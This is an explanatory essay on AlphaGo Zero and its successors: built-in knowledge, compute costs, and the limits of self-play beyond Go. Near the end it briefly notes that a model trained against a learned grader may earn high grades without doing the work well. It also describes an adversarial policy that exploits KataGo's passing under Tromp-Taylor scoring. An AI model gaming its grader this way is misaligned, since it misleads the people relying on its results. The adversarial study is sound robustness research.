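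According to Marcus, LeCun said that none of the ten candidates needed to be innate. Marcus thought this was hard to reconcile with LeCun's most famous work. In 1989, LeCun had introduced his research on convolution with the premise that a network can't generalise well on real problems without some prior knowledge of the task.

Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, gives a milder reading of LeCun's comments. He thinks LeCun was probably objecting to the particular way current networks achieve translational invariance, which is unlike anything in the brain. In the same discussion, LeCun accepted that designers could build in local connections, where each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood.

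LeCun explained his view further in a February 2018 discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, who studies how computers process language. According to *deep learning structure and innate priors* (See, 2018), Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption that designers build in will be wrong for some of the data. He claimed that a network without constraints such as convolution would work just as well but take longer to train.

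This is closer to Marcus's position than it sounds. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if AlphaGo Zero could do as well in comparable training time without convolution or something similar. Both men could be right. They disagree about how much the extra training time matters, which depends on how long it is. Doubling the training time would be inconvenient, but a millionfold increase would make training impossible in practice. The AlphaGo Zero experiments can't settle this, because all four network designs DeepMind compared used convolution.

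Buckner argues that the dispute should be about what kind of structure is innate, not whether any is. Philosophers who believed that knowledge comes from experience rarely thought that the mind starts with nothing. When John Locke compared the mind to blank paper, he meant that it has no ideas at birth, but he still thought that people are born with faculties such as memory. Buckner thinks someone who favours learning can accept built-in parts that are useful across many domains, but should worry about parts that suit only one.

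By this test, tree search and convolution are general machinery. LeCun told James Manyika of Google, in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), that finding answers to new problems by search is "absolutely crucial". He says the basic idea of having one component propose options and another evaluate them dates to the 1960s. Convolution was already widely used to recognise images, and Buckner notes that it also suits non-spatial data with the right kind of mathematical pattern. Marcus also says that DeepMind set the parameters of the convolutional layers to suit Go, and Buckner agrees that tuning a network to one game is harder to defend as general machinery. But Silver and colleagues say they based the network on the best image-recognition designs of the time, so most of these choices were not specific to Go.

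How general a part looks also depends on the range of tasks in the comparison. DeepMind tests for domain knowledge by asking what would have to change for another turn-based game, so anything that all such games share counts as general, including tree search. If the next task were driving a car, someone would have to replace or heavily modify the search, because no exact rules determine what other drivers will do. LeCun makes a related point about the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s that treated every problem as a search. Its method applied to nearly everything, but most interesting problems had far too many possibilities to search. A built-in part can be general in the sense that it isn't about Go and still work well only on problems that resemble Go in important ways.

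### Which wording holds up?

The phrase "without human data" is accurate. DeepMind used human games to measure AlphaGo Zero and to train a separate network for comparison, but AlphaGo Zero did not learn from them. "Without guidance" is accurate for each training run, which nobody interrupted. It is not accurate for the whole project, because people designed the program and tuned the search between runs.

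The claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "without domain knowledge beyond game rules" is nearly right, except that the researchers, not the program, worked out the game's symmetry from the rules. Silver and colleagues disclose this, although they introduce their list of domain knowledge by saying they have shown that superhuman performance is possible "without human domain knowledge". DeepMind also told the press that nothing in the algorithm was specific to Go, which is harder to defend. AlphaGo Zero's search rotates positions, which would make no sense in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Marcus points out that DeepMind left this step out when it applied AlphaZero to chess.

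"Tabula rasa" describes the network's values at the start of training, but not the program around them. Silver and Hassabis are right that the network initially "knows nothing about the game of Go". But the paper's title, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", is much too broad, because people discovered tree search and convolution and wrote them into the program. DeepMind showed that a program can master Go without human games and with almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

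## Did later programs need less built in, and what did that cost?

Over the next two years, DeepMind removed more of the built-in knowledge, and its programs played at least as well without it. They still needed thousands of specialised chips and millions of practice games. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, instead gave a program more knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero had and improved the way it learned. His program reached superhuman strength with about a fiftieth of the computation that a comparable program had used.

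### AlphaZero: the same method for three games

AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented it two months after AlphaGo Zero, and *Science* published a later version in 2018. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so each finished program was as narrow as AlphaGo Zero.

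AlphaZero does not use symmetry. AlphaGo Zero's rotations and reflections don't work in chess, and DeepMind left them out even for Go. The researchers also stopped tuning the search for each game and used the same settings for all three, except for the exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

Even without exploiting the board's symmetry, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. With over four times as many games and half as many simulations per move, it did roughly twice as much searching in total. Some of that extra searching may have made up for not using symmetry.

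AlphaZero still had the exact rules, and people had to translate them into numbers. For chess, the network's output is an 8-by-8 grid with 73 layers. The position on the grid shows which square a piece leaves, and the layer shows how it moves. There are 56 layers for straight-line moves of up to seven squares in eight directions, eight for knight moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero among the 4,672 combinations. The researchers also tried a plain list of moves, which made training slightly slower but gave almost the same final result, so AlphaZero didn't depend on the more careful encoding.

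### MuZero: look-ahead without the rules

The exact rules were now the most important thing people supplied about each game. It wasn't clear how well the search would work without them.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested this with MuZero, which learns its own model of each game. (*Nature* published the work in 2020.) The model has three functions, and training adjusts them together:

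1. **Representation:** s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). The function h turns the recent board positions, or the images on a video game screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. **Dynamics:** (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move. It produces the next hidden state and a prediction of any points scored along the way.
3. **Prediction:** (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The function f turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a real position.

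To evaluate move A followed by reply B, MuZero applies h to the real position, g to the result with move A, g again with move B, and then f to the final result, without ever computing what the board would look like after those moves.

In training, MuZero takes a position from an earlier game and runs its model through the next five moves played in that game. It then adjusts its functions so that the predictions at each step come closer to the search's move probabilities, the points scored and the result of the game. A hidden state only has to lead to accurate predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board or even contain enough information to redraw one.

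MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go, although its network had 16 blocks instead of 20, and matched it at chess and shogi. It trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but errors in its learned model did not ruin longer searches. With up to 10 seconds per move, it still played Go as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. MuZero also achieved the best average score of any program on 57 Atari video games. Longer searches helped much less there, and gains levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for these games.

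"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules", but that is true only of its look-ahead. In the real position, other software supplied the list of legal moves, carried out the chosen move and determined the result. People also supplied the grid, the encoding of each move, and the number of past positions the network receives. For chess, they raised that number from 8 to 100 so the program could predict draws correctly.

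These results count against part of Marcus's prediction that AlphaGo Zero would be unlikely to do as well with the rest of its human knowledge removed. DeepMind's programs could do without built-in knowledge of symmetry, and without being given the rules for look-ahead. But MuZero kept tree search and convolution, so it doesn't show whether a program could do as well without them.

### Chess without search

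In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first circulated as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues removed tree search from play and replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. The transformer receives a chess position as a row of 77 symbols, so the input doesn't directly show which squares are next to each other. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

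Another program had done the searching beforehand. The researchers collected positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish over 24 years. Stockfish searches many moves ahead, and its network had learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. The transformer could play without searching only because it had learned from a huge amount of search, and indirectly from human knowledge of chess.

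The largest transformer was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People often resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, and programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

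The transformer has trouble finishing games that it has almost won. When many moves all look certain to win, it may switch between plans and never carry one out. The researchers therefore consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all had estimated chances of winning above 99%, so the grandmaster rating is for a program that played without search only until it was clearly winning.

Search still helped the programs that had it. In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2299, while AlphaZero was rated 2470 with search and 1992 using only its value estimates. Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, was rated 2858 with search and 2418 without, so its network, which had learned from self-play, was stronger than the transformer even without search. Self-play is also not limited by the strength of a teacher, whereas Ruoss and colleagues think a program that learns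 from Stockfish's evaluations is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish.

### KataGo: putting knowledge of Go back in

Like AlphaGo Zero, Wu's program KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. But as Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, its network is given facts about the position that AlphaGo Zero's network had to learn to recognise. The input shows which stones have only one, two or three liberties (empty points next to their group), which areas are safe whatever the opponent does, and which stones can't escape capture in a ladder. KataGo therefore doesn't have to learn to spot ladders, which had given earlier programs trouble.

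KataGo also gets more information from each game. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate is trained only on who won. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo's network also has to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. When it misjudges a corner, the ownership error is in that corner, so the network should need fewer games to correct the mistake.

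Wu's other major changes could apply to many games. For example, KataGo searches thoroughly on only about a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. This lets it finish more games, which helps it learn to predict the winner, while the thorough searches still provide good examples for choosing moves. Wu measured how much each change helped by training a version without it for about two days.

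| Part removed | Specific to Go? | Training needed to reach the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 times as much |
| Go features and small rules for ending games | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Sharing information across the whole board ("global pooling") | No | 1.60 times |
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
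| Making the search try unlikely moves, then discounting the wasted visits | No | 1.25 times |

If the gains are independent, we can multiply them. The two Go-specific changes together then make training about 2.6 times as efficient, and the four general ones about 3.6 times. By this estimate, the improvements to the learning method contributed more than the knowledge of Go did.

All six techniques together give a factor of about 9, well short of the fiftyfold saving over ELF OpenGo. Wu thinks some of the rest comes from differences in the computing systems and their implementation. He also suspects 9 is an underestimate, because several of them were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

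KataGo partly answers Marcus's objection that AlphaGo Zero's network works on only one size of board. A single KataGo network can play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and under several versions of the rules. Its final layers combine information in a way that doesn't depend on the board's size. The answer is only partial because KataGo was trained on smaller boards, whereas a person can play on an unfamiliar size of board without practising first.

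### How much computing did training take?

One online summary of the AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as "Trained on 4 TPUs". A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. According to Silver and colleagues, four TPUs is what AlphaGo Zero used to play its matches. Training took far more, and we can estimate how many from the number of games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, which is an assumption, the shorter run required:

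4,900,000 games × 200 moves × 0.4 seconds = 392 million seconds of thinking

Three days contain 259,200 seconds, so about 1,500 machines must have been playing at once.

Each of these machines was probably a single TPU. In matches, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second on four TPUs, or 20,000 per TPU. In chess training, it ran 800 simulations in 0.04 seconds, which is also 20,000 per second. In Go training, it ran 800 simulations in 0.2 seconds, the same rate as AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 in 0.4 seconds, with a network of the same depth.

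AlphaZero also provides a check on the estimate, because DeepMind reported its hardware. The same calculation for its 21 million games of Go, played in 34 hours, gives about 6,900 TPUs. AlphaZero used 5,000, so the calculation overestimates somewhat, perhaps because games averaged fewer than the assumed 200 moves. If AlphaGo Zero's games were equally short, it needed about 1,100 TPUs. Either way, it trained on hundreds of times as many TPUs as the four in the summary.

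| Training run | Hardware for self-play | Time | Games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | 1,100–1,500 TPUs (estimate) | 3 days | 4.9 million | 9–12 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million | 19 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days | About 20 million | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | Up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 4.2 million | 1.4 GPU-years |

GPUs are graphics chips that many researchers use to train neural networks. A GPU-year and a TPU-year are different amounts of computation, so the totals are only roughly comparable. ELF OpenGo's total covers the 13 or 14 days up to its best version. Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero, which would imply about three days of training, not 34 hours.

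Facebook built ELF OpenGo (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) because DeepMind hadn't released AlphaGo Zero's code or trained networks. The researchers worked from DeepMind's papers and filled in some missing settings themselves, and their program reached superhuman strength after nine days of training. An earlier prototype, with 50 seconds per move, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who had no time limit. The final version was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, so the evidence that it is superhuman is good, though indirect.

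Volunteers also reproduced the method. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes how contributors to Leela Zero, an open-source program, donated time on their own GPUs. Training took years, and Wu notes that bugs slowed it early on. Leela Zero also learned partly from games that ELF OpenGo's networks had played, so it wasn't a fully independent test of the method.

These projects show that DeepMind's published description was enough to produce a superhuman program. The Go experts on DeepMind's team may have influenced the design, but others could use that design without their help.

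Rebuilding such a program has become much cheaper. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, training ELF OpenGo would cost about $650,000, and training KataGo about $12,000. Wu reports that several people have used his code to train programs from random play to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. The strongest programs still take a lot of computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, nearly 30 times as much as its first run.

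### How much practice did it take?

A person who plays five games of Go a day for 30 years will play about 55,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its shorter run, about 90 times as many, and 29 million in its longer run, about 530 times as many.

The number of games understates the difference, because at 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the shorter run involved about 1.6 trillion simulations. Nobody can examine anything like that many positions in a lifetime. But the comparison is also unfair to AlphaGo Zero, because a human student learns from books and teachers. Silver and colleagues point out that human knowledge of the game comes from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero had to work out some of that knowledge for itself, in addition to the training a single player needs.

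KataGo reduced computation much more than practice. It played 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. MuZero also needed a lot of practice. Its main Atari experiments used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version that repeatedly reanalysed its old games used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was about seven times the human testers' score, though well below that of the main version. Reusing old experience can therefore replace a lot of new experience, but 39 days of continuous play is still a long time to learn one video game.

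### Sutton and Brooks on built-in knowledge

Two essays from March 2019 give opposing views of what researchers should build into AI systems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that building in human knowledge tends to help at first but holds a field back later. He thought that general methods that can use more and more computation, especially search and learning, do better in the long run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in "A Better Lesson" that the successes of these methods had also depended on human ingenuity, including the design of convolutional networks. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the computing and the human work.

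The programs from AlphaGo to MuZero mostly support Sutton's argument. DeepMind stopped using human games, then the board's symmetry, then the rules of the game in look-ahead, and each new program at least matched the one before. Even KataGo fits the argument fairly well. In the two-day runs, it would have needed about 2.6 times as much training computation without its built-in knowledge of Go, and that becomes easier to afford as computing gets cheaper.

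Brooks is right that a lot of human design remained. People invented the tree search, the convolutional and residual layers, the self-play procedure and KataGo's general improvements. The chess transformer plays strongly without convolution, but it needed 15.3 billion evaluations from Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues also acknowledge that the developers of Leela Chess Zero have built transformers of similar size that play better with less computation because they are adapted to chess.

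The two positions are more compatible than they look. Sutton warns mainly against building in what people know about a subject, and he does not object to better ways of learning. Most of the human work that remained in these programs went into better ways of learning.

Their disagreement about cost is harder to settle, because the answer depends on how much computing power a developer has. DeepMind could use 5,000 TPUs, so it could manage without built-in knowledge of Go. Wu had fewer than 30 GPUs, and a factor of 2.6 would have lengthened his training from 19 days to about seven weeks. All these programs could also use extra computing power to get more practice, because a computer can play a complete game of Go or chess very quickly. If each attempt at a task takes an hour in the real world, 4.9 million attempts would take over 500 years, and faster chips wouldn't make each attempt shorter.

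## Why did Go suit this method, and where else has it worked?

Go suits a learning program in almost every way. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed its advantages in "AlphaGo, in context" in May 2017, a few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. Go is deterministic (nothing happens by chance) and fully observed (both players see everything). Its moves are discrete, so a program can list them. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, a game lasts only about 200 moves, and the result is clear and quick to obtain.

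Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, gave a similar list in *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018). He concluded that Go "is only hard within the context of the simplest category of AI problems". In his view, only the number of possible moves makes it challenging. Hassabis partly agreed. In a December 2018 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he called board games "quite easy in some ways" because the effect of each move is so well specified.

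### What each property does

Suppose the owner of a small grocery shop wanted a program to run it, trained the way DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. The biggest problem would be the lack of a simulator, which AlphaGo Zero needs for both its search and its practice games. Nobody can calculate what will happen if the shop raises the price of milk, and the owner can't go back to Monday and try a different price.

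Robots have the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes Chelsea Finn, who was using AI to control robot arms at Berkeley. She said simulations taught an arm basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap required real practice. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) suggests predicting events abstractly, without picturing every detail. MuZero did something like this for games.

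The search is easier in Go because each move leads to exactly one position, with no element of chance. A shop that orders 40 loaves may sell all of them on a sunny Saturday but only half on a wet one, so a search would have to cover many possible Saturdays and weight each by its probability. Programmers can manage this when they know the odds, as they do with the dice in backgammon, which a program learned to play at expert level through self-play in the 1990s. But nobody knows the exact odds of what a shop's customers will buy.

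Hidden information makes the value estimate less reliable. Two Mondays may look identical in the shop's records even though a rival is about to open across the street on one of them. A network given only the records has to assign both the same value, and the search then relies on that value.

The search also needs a manageable list of moves, because it gives each one a probability and counts its visits. If the shop sells 100 products and considers ten prices for each, it has 10^100 possible price lists, and the search could try only a tiny fraction of them.

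Short games make it easier to learn from the result. AlphaGo Zero labels every position in a game with the final winner, even if that player had just blundered, but these errors average out over millions of games. If a shop closed after three years, the same method would label every decision a failure, from signing the lease to placing the last stock order, and the owner would have only one result to learn from.

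In Go, the search makes learning easier by supplying a better target at every move. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning for language models, where training must identify which of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) led to the right answer.

Finally, the program needs a score that reflects what people want. The shop's profit is easy to count, but the owner probably also wants to treat the staff well and get home for dinner. If the score leaves these out, the program isn't trained to protect them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, was designed to engage people. Pedro Domingos told Quanta that racist insults turned out to be the best way to do it. Tay was offline in less than a day.

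Karpathy also listed the large stock of human games that AlphaGo could learn from, but AlphaGo Zero did without them.

### An easy game that the method finds hard

The method can fail even on a game with all these properties, such as Nim. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a simple rule. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against a perfect opponent.

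In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9. The remaining heaps are 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary, and every column has an even number of 1s.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. It did well on very small boards, but on larger ones its value estimates were often no better than random guesses. It could handle only boards with fewer than ten heaps, though they say one would expect it to handle 50 or more.

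Zhou and Riis attribute this mainly to neural networks' difficulty in learning whether a count is odd or even. Adding a single counter can turn a lost position into a won one, so positions that look almost the same can have opposite values. In Go, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. So the method also needs similar positions to usually have similar values, a condition neither list mentions. A shop meets it better than Nim does, since two similar Mondays usually bring in similar amounts of money.

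### Poker, StarCraft and Dota

Programs soon succeeded at games that lacked several of Go's advantages, though none used AlphaGo Zero's method unchanged. Poker lacks full observation, because players can't see each other's cards. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten four professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, before Karpathy wrote his list. It finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days.

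AlphaZero's kind of search is not theoretically sound when players have hidden information, as *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) points out. In a card game with bluffing, a large bet works better if the opponent can't tell whether it means a strong hand or a weak one, so its value depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. The cards and the bets so far are not enough to determine that value.

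The remedy is to redefine a position as a "public belief state", which consists of everything that all the players have seen, plus the probability of each hand that each player might hold. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example from a tiny version of poker with three cards. After the first player checks (declines to bet), the public belief state is the word "check" and two lists of three probabilities. A value network can evaluate this, which makes a search like AlphaZero's usable. The 2020 program ReBeL works this way. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards from a pack of 52, each list has up to 1,326 entries. A computer can handle lists of that size, but nobody could list everything a shop's customers and rivals might be thinking.

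Pluribus, a six-player poker program, used less computation. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it is stronger than top professionals. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it first worked out a "blueprint" strategy by having six copies of itself play one another. During a hand, it looks only a few moves ahead. Beyond that, as Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains, it assumes that each player will choose among four strategies: the blueprint, or versions of it that favour folding, calling or raising.

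StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. The programs that mastered them still learned through self-play but did not use a search tree to look ahead. Their networks choose each action directly and have a form of memory to help account for what is out of view.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | OpenAI Five (Dota 2) |
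|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game | About 200 | Thousands | About 20,000 |
| Choices at each decision | Up to 362 | About 10^26 | 8,000–80,000 |
| Hidden information? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned from human games? | No | Yes | No |
| Search tree? | Yes | No | No |
| Rewards in training | Result only | Result, plus rewards for following human strategies | Result, plus rewards for intermediate events |

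DeepMind's AlphaStar needed human games because it couldn't find good strategies by trial and error. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them before it learns to use them well. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game without some prior knowledge.

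The researchers therefore trained AlphaStar to imitate human replays, which alone placed it above 84% of players. They then started self-play from this version and penalized it for straying too far from human play. Langford had called exploration an unsolved problem in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, written when the original AlphaGo appeared. He also doubted whether AlphaGo's search would suit other board games, but AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi showed that it could.

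Ordinary self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock will learn to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. StarCraft's strategies can beat one another in the same circular way. For AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, DeepMind replaced simple self-play with a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main players. After 44 days in the league, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players. This is grandmaster level, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than the world's best players.

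Kurenkov wrote in March 2018 that games like Dota 2 were "far beyond our grasp right now". Within months, OpenAI's program beat a human team at a limited version of the five-against-five game. His longer essay that year, *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* in The Gradient, praised the result but noted that Dota 2 was still easy to simulate. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

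*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the program coped with such long games. The researchers gave it rewards for winning and rewards based on events such as collecting resources and characters dying. They chose these events from their familiarity with the game, a kind of domain knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Programmers also wrote the rules for buying items, and the program supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

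OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99% if we exclude the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game. So Kurenkov was wrong about how long Dota 2 would remain out of reach, but right that it was a much harder problem than Go. The program relied on a lot of human design, and it beat the champions under restricted rules.

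### Mathematics as a game

A computer can provide an exact score in some parts of mathematics too. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. DeepMind turned this into a one-player game in which each move corresponds to one multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

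AlphaProof applies the idea to mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), describes the program. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A "position" is a list of the statements it still has to prove, and a "move" is a line of Lean code. Lean either rejects the line or returns a new list. When the list is empty, the proof is complete and the theorem certainly follows from the stated assumptions. Lean therefore acts as both simulator and scoring rule. The program loses one point for each step, so it learns to prefer shorter proofs.

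Proving theorems in Lean still lacks two of Go's advantages. It has no fixed list of moves, because a line of Lean can be almost anything. AlphaProof uses a language model to propose likely lines and a tree search like AlphaZero's to select which to explore. The model first learned from a large amount of code and mathematical text, and then from proofs that people had written in Lean, so AlphaProof did not start from scratch.

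AlphaProof also has no opponent, so it needs a supply of problems to practise on. DeepMind had another language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that it could try to prove or disprove, and Lean could check the attempt.

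For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it has seen the problem. A language model generates a huge number of variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and AlphaProof practises on these for several days with the same reinforcement learning. By solving some of them, it learns techniques that may work on the original.

In July 2024, DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

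The comparison with the contestants favors AlphaProof. People translated the problems into Lean by hand before it started, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. But AlphaProof had to produce proofs with no gaps, and when a problem also asked for an answer, it had to find the answer itself.

The translation and the extra time soon proved unnecessary for olympiad problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores from language models that read the problems in ordinary language and worked within the contest's time limits. Human graders had to check those proofs, whereas a formal checker can judge millions of attempts without a person reading them, so it is still useful in training. Language-model developers use the same principle when they reward answers that a program can check, as DeepSeek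 did with R1-Zero.

### Work without a simulator or a checker

Robots have done well at physical tasks that engineers can simulate. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It learned in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. Household work is harder. Robohub reported in October 2026 that humanoid robots could sprint and box, but no robot system could reliably do the whole laundry process, and even folding was a challenge. Cloth is difficult to simulate because it crumples in many ways, and part of it is usually out of sight.

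A program can try millions of proofs and check each one automatically, but it has no such check for whether a business plan is sensible or a patient has received good advice. Developers can train a second model to grade such work, but the first may learn to get high grades without doing the work well, a problem similar to Tay's.

The critics of 2017 and 2018 were therefore right about the two properties that matter most, a simulator to practise in and a score that a computer can calculate. Every program in this section that learned by reinforcement had both. Hidden information, long games and enormous numbers of possible actions, which the critics had also listed, made learning harder, but researchers found ways round them within two years or so. Silver and Hassabis had named protein folding as a possible application in 2017, but DeepMind's AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures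 that laboratories had already worked out, and did not use self-play.

David Silver thinks that learning from experience can go much further. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems have already learned from most of the high-quality human data, and that copying people can't lead to discoveries people haven't made. They want systems to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. For the score, they propose using measurements from the world, such as exam results, energy use, profit or sales. A system could combine measurements to suit its user, such as heart rate, sleep and daily steps for someone who wants to get fitter, and adjust the mixture if the user was unhappy with the result. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

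This would give the grocery shop a score, which would be better than profit alone if the owner kept correcting it. It is less clear how the program would get enough practice. Silver and Sutton suggest that systems could learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of their actions. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that there is "a huge difference" between a perfect model and one that a system has learned, especially when reality is complex. MuZero could correct its model against millions of real games, whereas a shop has only about 300 trading days a year.

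## Is a superhuman Go program superhuman against every opponent?

Even with a perfect simulator and millions of practice games, a Go program can be far stronger than any professional and still lose to an opponent that a novice can beat. A rating measures a player's average strength against the opponents it usually meets, which can be very different from its worst-case strength, meaning how well it plays against the opponent it does worst against.

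Self-play makes such a gap likely because the program learns only from positions that come up when it plays itself. If neither side steers the game towards a kind of position, the network gets almost no practice at judging it. Idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs on a game as large as Go stop far short of that.

Game theorists measure a player's worst-case strength by its exploitability. This is the average result the best possible opponent would get against the player, minus the result that opponent would get against perfect play. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the opponent plays Black in half its games. The opponent would average at most 0 against a perfect player. If it wins 97% of its games against another player, it averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so that player's exploitability is at least 0.94, out of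 a maximum of 1.

### An attack that depended on the scoring rule

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for such an opponent for KataGo and describe two attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The earlier one won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker secures one corner and scatters stones around the rest of the board. KataGo passes, as if those stones were dead, and the attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The games use a version of Tromp-Taylor scoring that counts those stones as alive, so KataGo loses because it gets no points for the areas that contain them.

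KataGo would have won these games if the players had removed the dead stones before scoring, as people do. Some people therefore suggested that it passed early because its settings made it play more like a human. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off, and that KataGo had trained under the scoring rule they used. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. So it misjudged the game it was playing, though the objectors have a point that most people wouldn't call this being bad at Go.

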